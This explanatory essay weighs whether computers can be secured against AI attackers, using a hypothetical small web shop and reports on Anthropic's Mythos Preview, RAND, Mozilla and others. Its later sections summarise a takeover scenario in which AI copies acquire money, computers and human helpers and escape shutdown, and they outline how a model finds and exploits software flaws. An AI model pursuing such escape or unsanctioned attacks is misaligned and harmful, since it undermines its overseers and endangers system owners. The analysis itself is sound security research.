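# Securing a computer system against a capable AI attacker: how exploits are obtained and paid for, and how far defences hold

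## What it means to secure a system against an attacker

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who have no right to use them. Van Oorschot's university textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021) defines it to include preventing intrusions, detecting those that succeed and recovering from them. For most of the field's history, the attacker has been a person or an organisation with limited time and expertise. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that by the company's account could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The announcement gave practical importance to the older question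 of whether anyone can secure a computer against an attacker that is itself a program, writes its own code and may have money to spend.

### A small company's web server

Suppose a company of twelve people, Marlow Tiles, sells tiles through its own website. It rents one server, which runs an operating system, a shop program that Marlow bought from a software maker, and a database of customers' names, addresses and orders. Customers can upload photographs of their kitchens to get advice. One employee maintains the server on Friday afternoons, among other duties.

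A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is an error in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. If the shop program mishandles certain malformed photographs, that is a vulnerability. So is an administrator account that still has its factory password. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures in its glossary definition.

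An *exploit* is a working means of using a vulnerability to gain something. The flaw in Marlow's shop program may only crash it. An exploit would be a photograph file that, once uploaded, gives the sender control of the program. If the sender can then run their own programs on Marlow's server from elsewhere on the network, they have *remote code execution*. A flaw does not always lead to an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe one, in software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, that Mythos Preview could not turn into a working exploit.

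A flaw in the shop program is a *zero-day* as long as the program's maker does not know of it, and during that time no fix exists. NIST's *zero day attack* entry refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability without specifying who did not know of it. The term depends on the maker's knowledge, since an attacker may have known of the flaw for years. Once the maker learns of the flaw and publishes a correction, called a *patch*, the flaw becomes an *n-day*. An n-day is public and usually has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it on every machine that lacks the patch. Marlow's *patch window* runs from the day the patch is published to the Friday when the employee installs it.

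A patch removes the flaw, while a *mitigation* leaves it in place but makes it harder or impossible to exploit. Marlow could mitigate the flaw by switching off photograph uploads, or by confining the shop program so that whoever controls it cannot touch the rest of the machine. To get past the confinement, an attacker would need an *exploit chain*, which uses several vulnerabilities in sequence because none suffices alone. The attacker would use one flaw to take over the shop program and another, in the operating system, to break out of the confinement. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities.

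### Secure against whom

Van Oorschot thinks it unlikely that two friends, asked separately to explain the sentence "This computer is secure", would write down the same thing. He therefore defines security relative to a policy, a statement of what the system does and does not allow, and then asks against whom and against what types of attack the policy must hold. The answer is a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what must be protected. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, breaks threat modelling into four questions for a team: what is it working on, what can go wrong, what will it do about that, and did it do a good job?

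Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker as well as the machine. Marlow's fully patched server is probably secure against a bored teenager with downloaded tools, but probably insecure against an intelligence service that wants one customer's address.

The boundary of the "system" also needs stating. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020), the opening chapter of his textbook, lists six meanings of the word, from a single component up to the whole arrangement of equipment, staff, managers and customers. Vendors mostly mean the component, while a business that suffers a break-in usually needs the widest sense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation, includes a case that shows what too narrow a boundary can miss. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program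 on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

Threat models also feed estimates of risk. A common formula, which van Oorschot explains and then warns about, is

R = T · V · C

where T is the probability that someone launches a given attack in a given period, V reflects whether a matching vulnerability exists, and C is the loss if the attack succeeds. Take V = 1 for an unpatched shop program and C = $200,000. If the chance of an attack this year is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2,000; at 50 per cent it is $100,000. The warning is that nobody can fill in T with much confidence, because data on serious incidents are scarce and unstable and because unknown, intelligent attackers do not behave like light bulbs with a known failure rate. The formula is still useful for seeing where cheap automated attack would bite first. Marlow may have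 had holes for years, protected mainly by the fact that few skilled people thought a tile shop worth a week of their time.

### RAND's graded answer

RAND's study rates security on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. It examines the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do, and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and five security levels (SL). Each level describes what a system needs to withstand the matching class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions.

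| Class and level | One operation is roughly comparable to | Examples | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | No number set |
| OC2 / SL2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | No number set |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Two |
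| OC4 / SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Four |
| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Eight |

The claims become less certain as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The layers in the last column are *defence-in-depth*, protections arranged so that the failure of one does not compromise the system. RAND asks for four at SL4 because attackers of that class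 may hold large numbers of zero-days, but how much protection four layers give depends on how independently they fail.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top of the scale is therefore a compromise between informed opinions, with little public evidence to settle the disagreement. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links and limited connectivity. Marlow could not operate under those restrictions because, as a web shop, it has to accept input from strangers.

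Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated several routes to research secrets as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, a low class of attacker. These routes include exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tricking staff. They rely on the defender's human and procedural failures, so they require little of the attacker.

### What an attacker has to get done

An intrusion through a software flaw comes down to six tasks, whoever carries it out.

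1. *Reach the system.* The attacker needs some place to send input, and all such places together form the *attack surface*. Marlow's website is open to anyone, so this costs almost nothing. Reaching a machine with no network connection can take months, money and a person on the premises.
2. *Hold a usable flaw.* Finding a zero-day takes skill and time; buying an exploit for one takes money and a willing seller. An n-day needs much less of either. RAND ranks flaws that already have a patch as the easiest to acquire and the least valuable, and a steady supply of zero-days as the hardest and most valuable.
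3. *Make the exploit reliable.* An attempt that fails may crash the shop program and alert the employee. Reliability comes mostly from skill and from time spent testing on a copy.
4. *Pass the remaining layers.* This calls for further flaws, stolen passwords or mistakes in configuration, and for time to learn a network the attacker has never seen.
5. *Stay unnoticed long enough.* Skill matters here, and so does restraint. Each extra day gives the defender another chance to look, though RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery.
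6. *Reach the goal.* Copying Marlow's customer list takes minutes. Moving a very large file out of a monitored network, or turning stolen data into cash, takes longer and may need accomplices.

An attacker who lacks the skill to find a flaw and write a reliable exploit can buy both, because someone else can make them in advance. Money helps less with the later tasks, which depend on the particular network. Time can replace skill across the widest range of tasks. RAND quotes Mark Dowd, a specialist in finding software flaws, on how a persistent attacker changes a defender's reasoning: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." RAND therefore concentrates its SL3 measures on reducing the attack surface, and assumes that the attacker may have studied the system for longer than its developers did.

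Not every intruder performs all six tasks. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that include bribery, physical break-in and tampering with suppliers' products. An attacker who persuades Marlow's employee to reveal a password needs neither a software flaw nor an exploit, so even perfect shop software would not make that attack harder.

### When the attacker is an AI model

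The clearest description of the change comes from Anthropic, which has the most interest in presenting its model as capable. To test open-source programs, its staff put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report. To cover a whole codebase, it first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then each worked on a different file, starting with the highest rated. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for remote code execution exploits in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. They acknowledge that outsiders will find some of their claims hard to verify, because they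 withheld details of flaws that had not yet been patched.

Of the six tasks, this evidence bears mainly on finding a flaw and making an exploit work. An operator can copy skill that took a person years to acquire, and the time available is no longer limited to one expert's working week. The isolated machine had no defender watching for intruders and no unfamiliar network to cross, so the set-up gives little information about staying unnoticed. Anthropic gave each copy a different file partly because the copies would otherwise be more likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times, so a thousand copies are not equivalent to a thousand independent experts.

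A capable AI attacker fits badly into RAND's classes. RAND deliberately combined expertise, staff, budget and infrastructure into one scale, on which each class has everything the classes below it have. Many copies of a model might do the code-reading of a hundred specialists on a hobbyist's budget, but without a state's legal cover or access to communications networks. A defender would therefore underrate the attacker if they classed it by budget, and credit it with powers it lacks if they classed it by labour. RAND's feasibility scores also describe a single operation. The study notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations, and copying a model makes repeated attempts cheap.

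A model with money could make up for some of what it lacks by renting computers to run more copies of itself, buying an exploit it failed to build, or hiring a person for work that software cannot do. It would first have to obtain the money and find people willing to deal with it.

### Who is using the model

*A person using a model* is the nearest case to ordinary crime. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that computers have separated the ability to do something from the skill it once required. The "script kiddies" of earlier decades ran attack tools that others had written and that they barely understood, and AI models widen that gap. Skilled attackers, he adds, still get more out of the same model. A person chooses the goal and the victim and supplies the money, so the police can arrest that person and a model's developer can refuse to serve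 them. Schneier expects refusals to fail in the long run, because freely downloadable models have no such restrictions and are, he claims, just as good when combined. The essay offers no test results for the claim about combined models, and how long refusals can delay attackers depends on whether it is true.

*A model acting without authorization* attacks a machine although nobody asked it to. A model that a company already uses as a coding assistant may begin inside the network with company-issued passwords, which puts it closer to RAND's insider than to a stranger at Marlow's website. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already count internal AI tools among the ways secrets can leak, through assistants with broad access to code or through models whose training data an adversary has tampered with. An unauthorized model also has a weakness that a human criminal lacks, because the operator of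 the hardware it runs on can read its logs and switch it off. To escape that dependence, it would need computers elsewhere and a way to pay for them, so the ability to acquire money matters more here than in the other cases.

*A defender using the same model* can do the same search with several advantages. The maker of Marlow's shop program has the source code, need not hide, and can repair a flaw without first building a reliable exploit for it. Attack and defence require the same knowledge. Schneier compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without teaching them how poisons work. Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, as they did from fuzzers, which feed software random input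 until something breaks, but they allow that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Even after the maker repairs a flaw, Marlow remains exposed until the employee installs the new version.

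## Three answers to whether such a system can be secured

If attackers and defenders can use the same model, the question is which side gains more from it, and for how long. Some software makers and security companies expect defenders to win. Some writers on the dangers of advanced AI expect a sufficiently capable attacker to keep finding a way in. Several researchers, including Schneier, think the outcome depends on how much each side invests, how quickly fixes reach machines, and who has the best models.

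### Defenders can win

In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox web browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from the experience that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Until then the company had the more modest aim of making Firefox exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and so valuable that even they would hesitate to waste one on an ordinary target. Nobody expected to eliminate exploits, because the attack surface was too large for the tools available. Fuzzers reach some parts of the code much more easily than others. Experts had to find what the fuzzers missed by reading the source code and reasoning about it, and there were few such experts.

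Mozilla's case for a change rests on four premises.

1. A program contains a finite number of flaws.
2. Attackers owed their long-term advantage to flaws that people could find and machines could not. An attacker could spend months of expert work on one such flaw, while the defender would have needed the same quality of work on every part of the program.
3. Models can now find those flaws too. Mozilla reports no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot.
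4. No large reserve of stranger flaws lies beyond human understanding. An elite researcher could have found every flaw the model found, and Firefox's developers built it in modules so that people could reason about whether it was correct.

If all four hold, defenders can cheaply find and remove any flaw an attacker could find. The third premise has good support for one program, since Mozilla has spent years judging the work of leading researchers, although it was working with Anthropic and is reporting its own impression. The fourth is weaker, because Mozilla can't count the flaws that both its experts and the model missed, and one model's output is weak evidence of what a better model would find. Mozilla also qualifies the argument in a footnote, saying that if AI writes more and more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws may multiply at least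 as fast as models can find them.

The defender also has the code first, since a software maker can search a new version for flaws before anyone outside the company has a copy. If the maker of Marlow's shop program removes a flaw at that stage, no attacker can use it and Marlow has no patch to install. This head start is one reason Carlini and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. They still say the transition "may be tumultuous", because the software already in use was never searched this way.

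Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, makes a further argument (PentesterLab, 2026). Modern exploits usually chain several flaws, so the defender can break an exploit by fixing any one of them. If each flaw in a chain of four has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a round of repairs, independently of the others, the whole chain has a 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, chance of surviving one round and about a 17 per cent chance of surviving two. The defender doesn't need to know which flaws are in the chain. An attacker who holds spare flaws for each link would have better odds than these.

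Nyffenegger also thinks defenders have better tools. Teams that develop exploits for sale work in secret, many of them on networks with no internet connection, so they can't send their work to a commercial model and must use weaker ones on their own machines. A software maker can show its own code to the best model on the market. Relying on weaker models handicaps those teams, but this limit doesn't apply to a criminal who has an account with an AI company and manages to hide what the work is for, or to a frontier model that is itself the attacker.

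### A smarter attacker keeps the advantage

A defender has to close every path into a system because an attacker needs only one. Mozilla agrees that this has favoured attackers so far. Pessimists add that intelligence makes the imbalance worse, because a cleverer attacker can find paths the defender never imagined.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) sets out the reasoning. It is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Coral, a security professional, asks her companion Amber to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

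10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

The program could process a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without misbehaving. But an adversary who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random, and may go straight to a harmful one. Years of trouble-free service are therefore little evidence that Marlow's shop program would withstand a deliberate attack.

Coral is also sceptical about adding more obstacles. Amber suggests protecting a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else on the computer. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys. The keys wouldn't protect the file independently, because an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the extra code that hides the fourth may contain the flaw that makes this possible. Coral would instead store a *hash* of each password, a scrambled form that lets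 the computer check a password without being able to recover it. Someone who steals the file then has nothing that the computer will accept as a password, so her design doesn't depend on keeping intruders from reading the file.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral says that an attacker's intelligence is irrelevant if a system has no way of misbehaving at all, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Mozilla hopes to approach that condition by finding and removing flaws. Coral thinks that reaching it takes a rare skill in design, that people with the skill still fail sometimes, and that people without it always fail once a system is at all complex. The dialogue supports this with examples but gives no failure rates. Yudkowsky wrote it years before any model could read code as an expert does, so it doesn't consider what a defender could achieve with one.

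Most computers have nothing like Firefox's security team. Small companies' mail servers, cheap cameras and internet radios go unpatched for years, and they are usually left alone because a break-in would cost more than it would bring in. Suppose a thief could sell Marlow's customer list for $500. Hiring a specialist for a week at $5,000 would lose money. But if a model can make an attempt for $20 and succeeds one time in ten, the expected return is $50, and the thief gains $30 on average from each small company attacked. In the risk formula R = T · V · C, this raises T, the probability of an attack, even though Marlow's server is no weaker than before. Systems that were safe only because they weren't worth attacking lose that protection all at once, and better defensive tools do little for a machine that nobody maintains.

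Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* takes the argument furthest. He leaves aside whether AI systems would ever want to act against people and asks what a large number of them could do if they did. He assumes that each system is no more capable than a skilled human, and that it takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, which by his comparison is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit people to hold property for them, so switching off one data centre would no longer stop them. He argues that limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger, because a single system that found enough security holes could reach other machines and grow from there.

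The premise about security holes is the one that matters most for whether anyone can secure a computer, and Karnofsky gives it the least support. It is his "general impression" that holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. He backs this with a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations and a cartoon, and admits that the cartoon is not rigorous evidence. Mozilla's search bears him out about the recent past, since even a carefully guarded browser contained hundreds of flaws, but the same search removed them. His point about numbers also works for defenders, who could run millions of copies of their own. Karnofsky's attackers have a decisive majority partly because he supposes that most of the AI systems people turn to for help would join the other side. (He has since joined Anthropic, where according to a profile by the podcast Clearer Thinking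 he works on the company's safety policy.)

### It depends on scale, timing and access

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) what happens when attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. An invader can go round half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

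Their model has a system with N flaws. The attacker makes an effort A and the defender an effort D, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days that the attacker can expect to hold is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed. For a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

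| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and extra effort by both increases the number of flaws that only the attacker has found. Once each side has found half of the flaws, that number begins to fall. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who puts in 5, but 10 units against a defender who puts in 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in effort on both sides, so improving the tools can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

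This pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything. Missile defence seems to work differently. If an attacker and a warship both fire more missiles, more of the attacker's get through, because the ship probably cannot fill the sky around it with interceptors. Defenders of software therefore gain the later advantage only if flaws are finite, as Mozilla assumes.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort is equally productive until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds even if the finds overlap or later effort yields less. Overlap helps the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human researchers do.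 Anthropic gives each copy of its model a different file, which also suggests that automated finds overlap. Because of this possible overlap, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but they say defenders clearly benefit in the long run if they can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that defenders achieve very little by searching for flaws, because a flaw they find is unlikely to be one that an attacker has already found. The model's results support his argument at low levels of effort. In the first row of the table, the defender's work reduces the attacker's expected stock only from 1 to 0.9.

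The small example also makes the end of the process look tidier than it would be. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990, the defender has found 99 per cent of them, but the attacker can still expect to hold about ten zero-days. Whether ten are enough depends on where they are and how many a chain requires. The formula also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, as though Marlow's employee installed every patch immediately.

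*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that defenders benefit from this effect only if they invest. With D at zero, each extra unit of A gives the attacker another zero-day until none are left to find. The article is about "trailing-edge organizations", and Marlow is one. Mozilla could put other work aside to concentrate on repairs, whereas Marlow has one employee on Friday afternoons and depends on what its software maker does.

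Schneier's recent writing is mostly about timing. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), which he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, warned that attackers had long had the advantage and that AI might "tip the scales completely". They argued that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and that it might look for new flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand. They imagined a slower sequence for defenders: researchers get better tools, companies turn those tools into a routine service, software makers search and repair code before release, and eventually customers generate their own patches for software they have bought. They called all of this speculation.

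Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, posted in April 2026, is deliberately more optimistic and divides software by who can repair it. New software favours the defender. So does a program that an AI model writes for one user, because an outside attacker usually has no copy to study. Old software is harder to defend, as is the software in cameras, refrigerators and industrial equipment. Many of these products have no team to maintain them, and some can't accept updates. If defenders can find flaws in such products but can't reliably fix them, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate there. Where software is sound, he expects them to target its users.

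He names five unknowns that will decide how far the optimistic picture comes true:

1. how well models can find flaws in commercial software without its source code;
2. how much better they will get at writing secure code;
3. how quickly they can produce reliable updates, and customers install them;
4. how plentiful and how well hidden the remaining flaws are, and how far attackers coordinate;
5. whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on.

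Evidence on the first of these came the day Schneier posted the essay, when Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could produce exploits for closed-source software.

Schneier expects the AI companies' controls to fail because people can run models on their own computers. Nyffenegger thinks attackers who rely on those models are at a disadvantage, because the models are months behind the best ones. Each may be right about a different target. Someone who wants to break into a fully patched browser needs the best model available, while a thief who wants Marlow's customer list may manage with last year's model.

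Schneier endorses Mozilla's conclusion in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writing that the technology favours defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. He doesn't expect all of them to manage it. In an article summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), he and Barath Raghavan say there may be "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up.

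*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, and instead asks whether and how AI will shift it. The term "offense-defense balance" can refer to the damage an attack does, to a country's exposure to coercion, or to how difficult and costly attacks are. These can change independently. For example, AI could make break-ins cheaper and more frequent while defenders limit the harm each one does.

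### The price of a simple system

Even Yudkowsky allows that standard practice may be enough for some systems. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that for a very simple system on the internet, a smart programmer could perhaps look up the usual protections and rely on well-checked, off-the-shelf software. Such simple systems do little, though, and Coral regards a very novel system as "serious business".

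Suppose Marlow puts a computer with no network connection in a locked room. The computer runs one short program that calculates how many tiles will cover a floor, and specialists have proved mathematically that the program meets its specification. An attacker on the internet, however intelligent, can't send the computer anything. But anyone who wants a calculation has to walk to the room, and Marlow will soon want the computer to do more.

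| Marlow adds | What Marlow gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists on a memory stick | Quotes at current prices | A way to get input to the machine without entering the room |
| A link to the office network | Quotes at every desk | Every office computer as a possible starting point |
| A public website | Customers who can help themselves | The ability to send input from anywhere |
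| Photograph uploads | Advice on customers' kitchens | Complicated software that has to interpret strangers' files |
| Automatic updates | Prompt repairs | A route through the software maker's own systems |

Each addition enlarges the attack surface, and the proof covers none of the new parts. The parts can also affect one another in ways nobody planned, and the number of pairs that could interact rises from 10 with five functions to 190 with twenty. Allowing updates gives an attacker another way in, but without them the machine keeps every flaw it started with.

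Isolation also limits attackers. The exploit developers Nyffenegger describes cut themselves off from the internet to protect their secrets, so they can't use the best models.

Yudkowsky's idea of simplicity offers a partial solution. Coral holds that the explanation of why the system is safe has to be simple. Hashing passwords adds a step to the program but shortens that explanation. Marlow could similarly delete each customer's address once the tiles have arrived and the complaints period has ended. An attacker could not then take that address from the server, however many flaws remained in the shop program. Marlow could no longer send those customers a catalogue, and the addresses for current orders would still be at risk.

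### The facts in dispute

The three disagree partly because they use different examples. Mozilla's is a browser with a full-time security team, Karnofsky's is hundreds of millions of coordinated attackers, and Schneier's range from new programs to refrigerators. The rest of the disagreement is about facts.

- **How many flaws are left after a thorough search, and how fast do new ones appear?** Mozilla's hopes and the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve both require defenders to remove flaws faster than developers, or their AI tools, create them.
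- **Do attackers and defenders with similar models find the same flaws?** The more their finds overlap, the more each repair takes away from the attacker.
- **Will stronger models find kinds of flaw that no person or present model can?** Mozilla expects not. If it is wrong, a defender with last year's model could search everything and still be open to an attacker with this year's.
- **How soon do repairs reach the machines that need them?** Schneier's agreement with Mozilla depends on this, and so does Marlow's safety.
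- **Do protective layers fail separately or together?** Nyffenegger counts on breaking one link in a chain. Coral's seven keys are an example of protections that fall to a single discovery.
- **Who has the best models, and how long does their lead last?** A head start for defenders helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers catch up.
- **Can an AI system acquire money, computers and human help without anyone stopping it?** Karnofsky's argument needs the answer to be yes.

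## Finding a flaw and building a working exploit

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who finds a flaw the defender has missed immediately has a zero-day. In practice, the attacker still has to show that the flaw is real and build an exploit for it. In NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, New York University professor Brendan Dolan-Gavitt said that zero-day attacks were rare because few people could do all of this. Models have since made parts of the work very cheap, but the prices researchers quote usually cover only some of those parts.

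### Three tasks

Suppose a model reads the code of Marlow's shop program and reports that a certain malformed photograph would make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The flaw is still only suspected, because a check elsewhere in the program may reject the file first. To prove it, someone has to produce the photograph and show that it triggers the error. They then have to turn the file into an exploit that works reliably while the operating system's protections are on.

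A flaw can pass the first two stages and fail the third. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library that many large services use. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes where they don't belong, but Anthropic's team thinks it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Anthropic's researchers might have concluded from reading the code that a standard protection made a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD harmless, but the protection did not cover that piece of code. The model spent several hours searching hundreds of files and built an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server. An outside company had shown that the older model Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Building the exploit showed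 that the flaw was dangerous, so this work also has some value for defenders, who need to know which flaws to repair first.

### What a machine can check

Operating systems and browsers are mostly written in languages that let a program handle memory directly, and many of their worst flaws are mistakes in doing so. A checking tool called Address Sanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, so a model can try an input and learn within moments whether it triggers such a mistake, without asking an expert. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real.

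Suppose a model reports 200 suspected flaws in Marlow's shop program, and 20 of them are real. If all 200 concern memory, the tool rules out most of the 180 false ones with almost no effort. If an expert has to check each one instead, at two hours apiece, the work takes 400 hours, or 20 hours per real flaw.

Logic errors are closer to the second case. The program runs exactly as written, but it doesn't do what its programmers intended. If the shop program shows a customer's address to anyone who types in an order number, nothing crashes and no memory is misused, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing that addresses are private. This is why fuzzers are poor at finding such errors.

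| Task | Memory error | Error of logic |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Models can, and so can fuzzers in some code | Models can; fuzzers have no crash to look for |
| Prove it | A tool detects the forbidden access | Someone has to know what the program should forbid |
| Make it usable | Often hard, and may need further flaws | Sometimes immediate, as when a login page lets anyone in |

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They report that it found ways to log in to web applications without a password or a second login code, but acknowledge that they can't confirm such findings nearly as well as memory errors. No developer had yet fixed any of the web application flaws they reported, so they gave no details that an outsider could test. Most of their detailed examples are memory errors, partly because these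 are easy to verify.

To check its thousands of other findings, Anthropic had professional contractors review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. From this Anthropic estimates that the model has found more than a thousand critical flaws, if the rest of the findings are as good. But the 198 reports are unlikely to be typical, because the model had already filtered its own reports and Anthropic sent the most severe ones for human review first. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's ratings before deciding on their own.

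When nobody checks an exploit before publishing it, readers have to test it themselves. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released security fixes on 21 October 2026, hundreds of claimed exploits appeared that didn't work. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google thinks AI probably wrote them, and that defenders had to spend time testing them.

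### Two models and the same Firefox flaws

Anthropic's clearest evidence on the third task comes from an experiment in which the first two were already done. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in Firefox 148. Anthropic asked the model to turn the flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and gained only partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts.

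Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number of attempts. If each model made 600 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.3 per cent to 30 per cent. Each of the 181 exploits represents one successful attempt, so many of them may use the same few flaws.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A model like that mostly helps defenders. On this evidence, the gap between the two abilities was much smaller in Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it didn't train the model to exploit flaws and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

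The target was easier to exploit than a real browser. Anthropic used a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but without the sandbox that isolates this part from the rest of the computer. An exploit that works there would need at least one more flaw to take over a user's machine. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview did find and combine flaws in several complete browsers by itself, but people then worked with it to make the exploits more damaging. One result was a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system.

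Nobody outside Anthropic could check the browser exploits in April, because the flaws were still unpatched. The company instead published a cryptographic fingerprint of each document and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A fingerprint proves only that the company held a particular file on that date, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty.

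### The price of one lucky run

Anthropic reported running Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious, found in a run that cost less than $50, was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network.

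Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so a searcher has to pay for the others as well. If a run costs c and has a probability p of finding the flaw, the average spending up to the first success is

c / p

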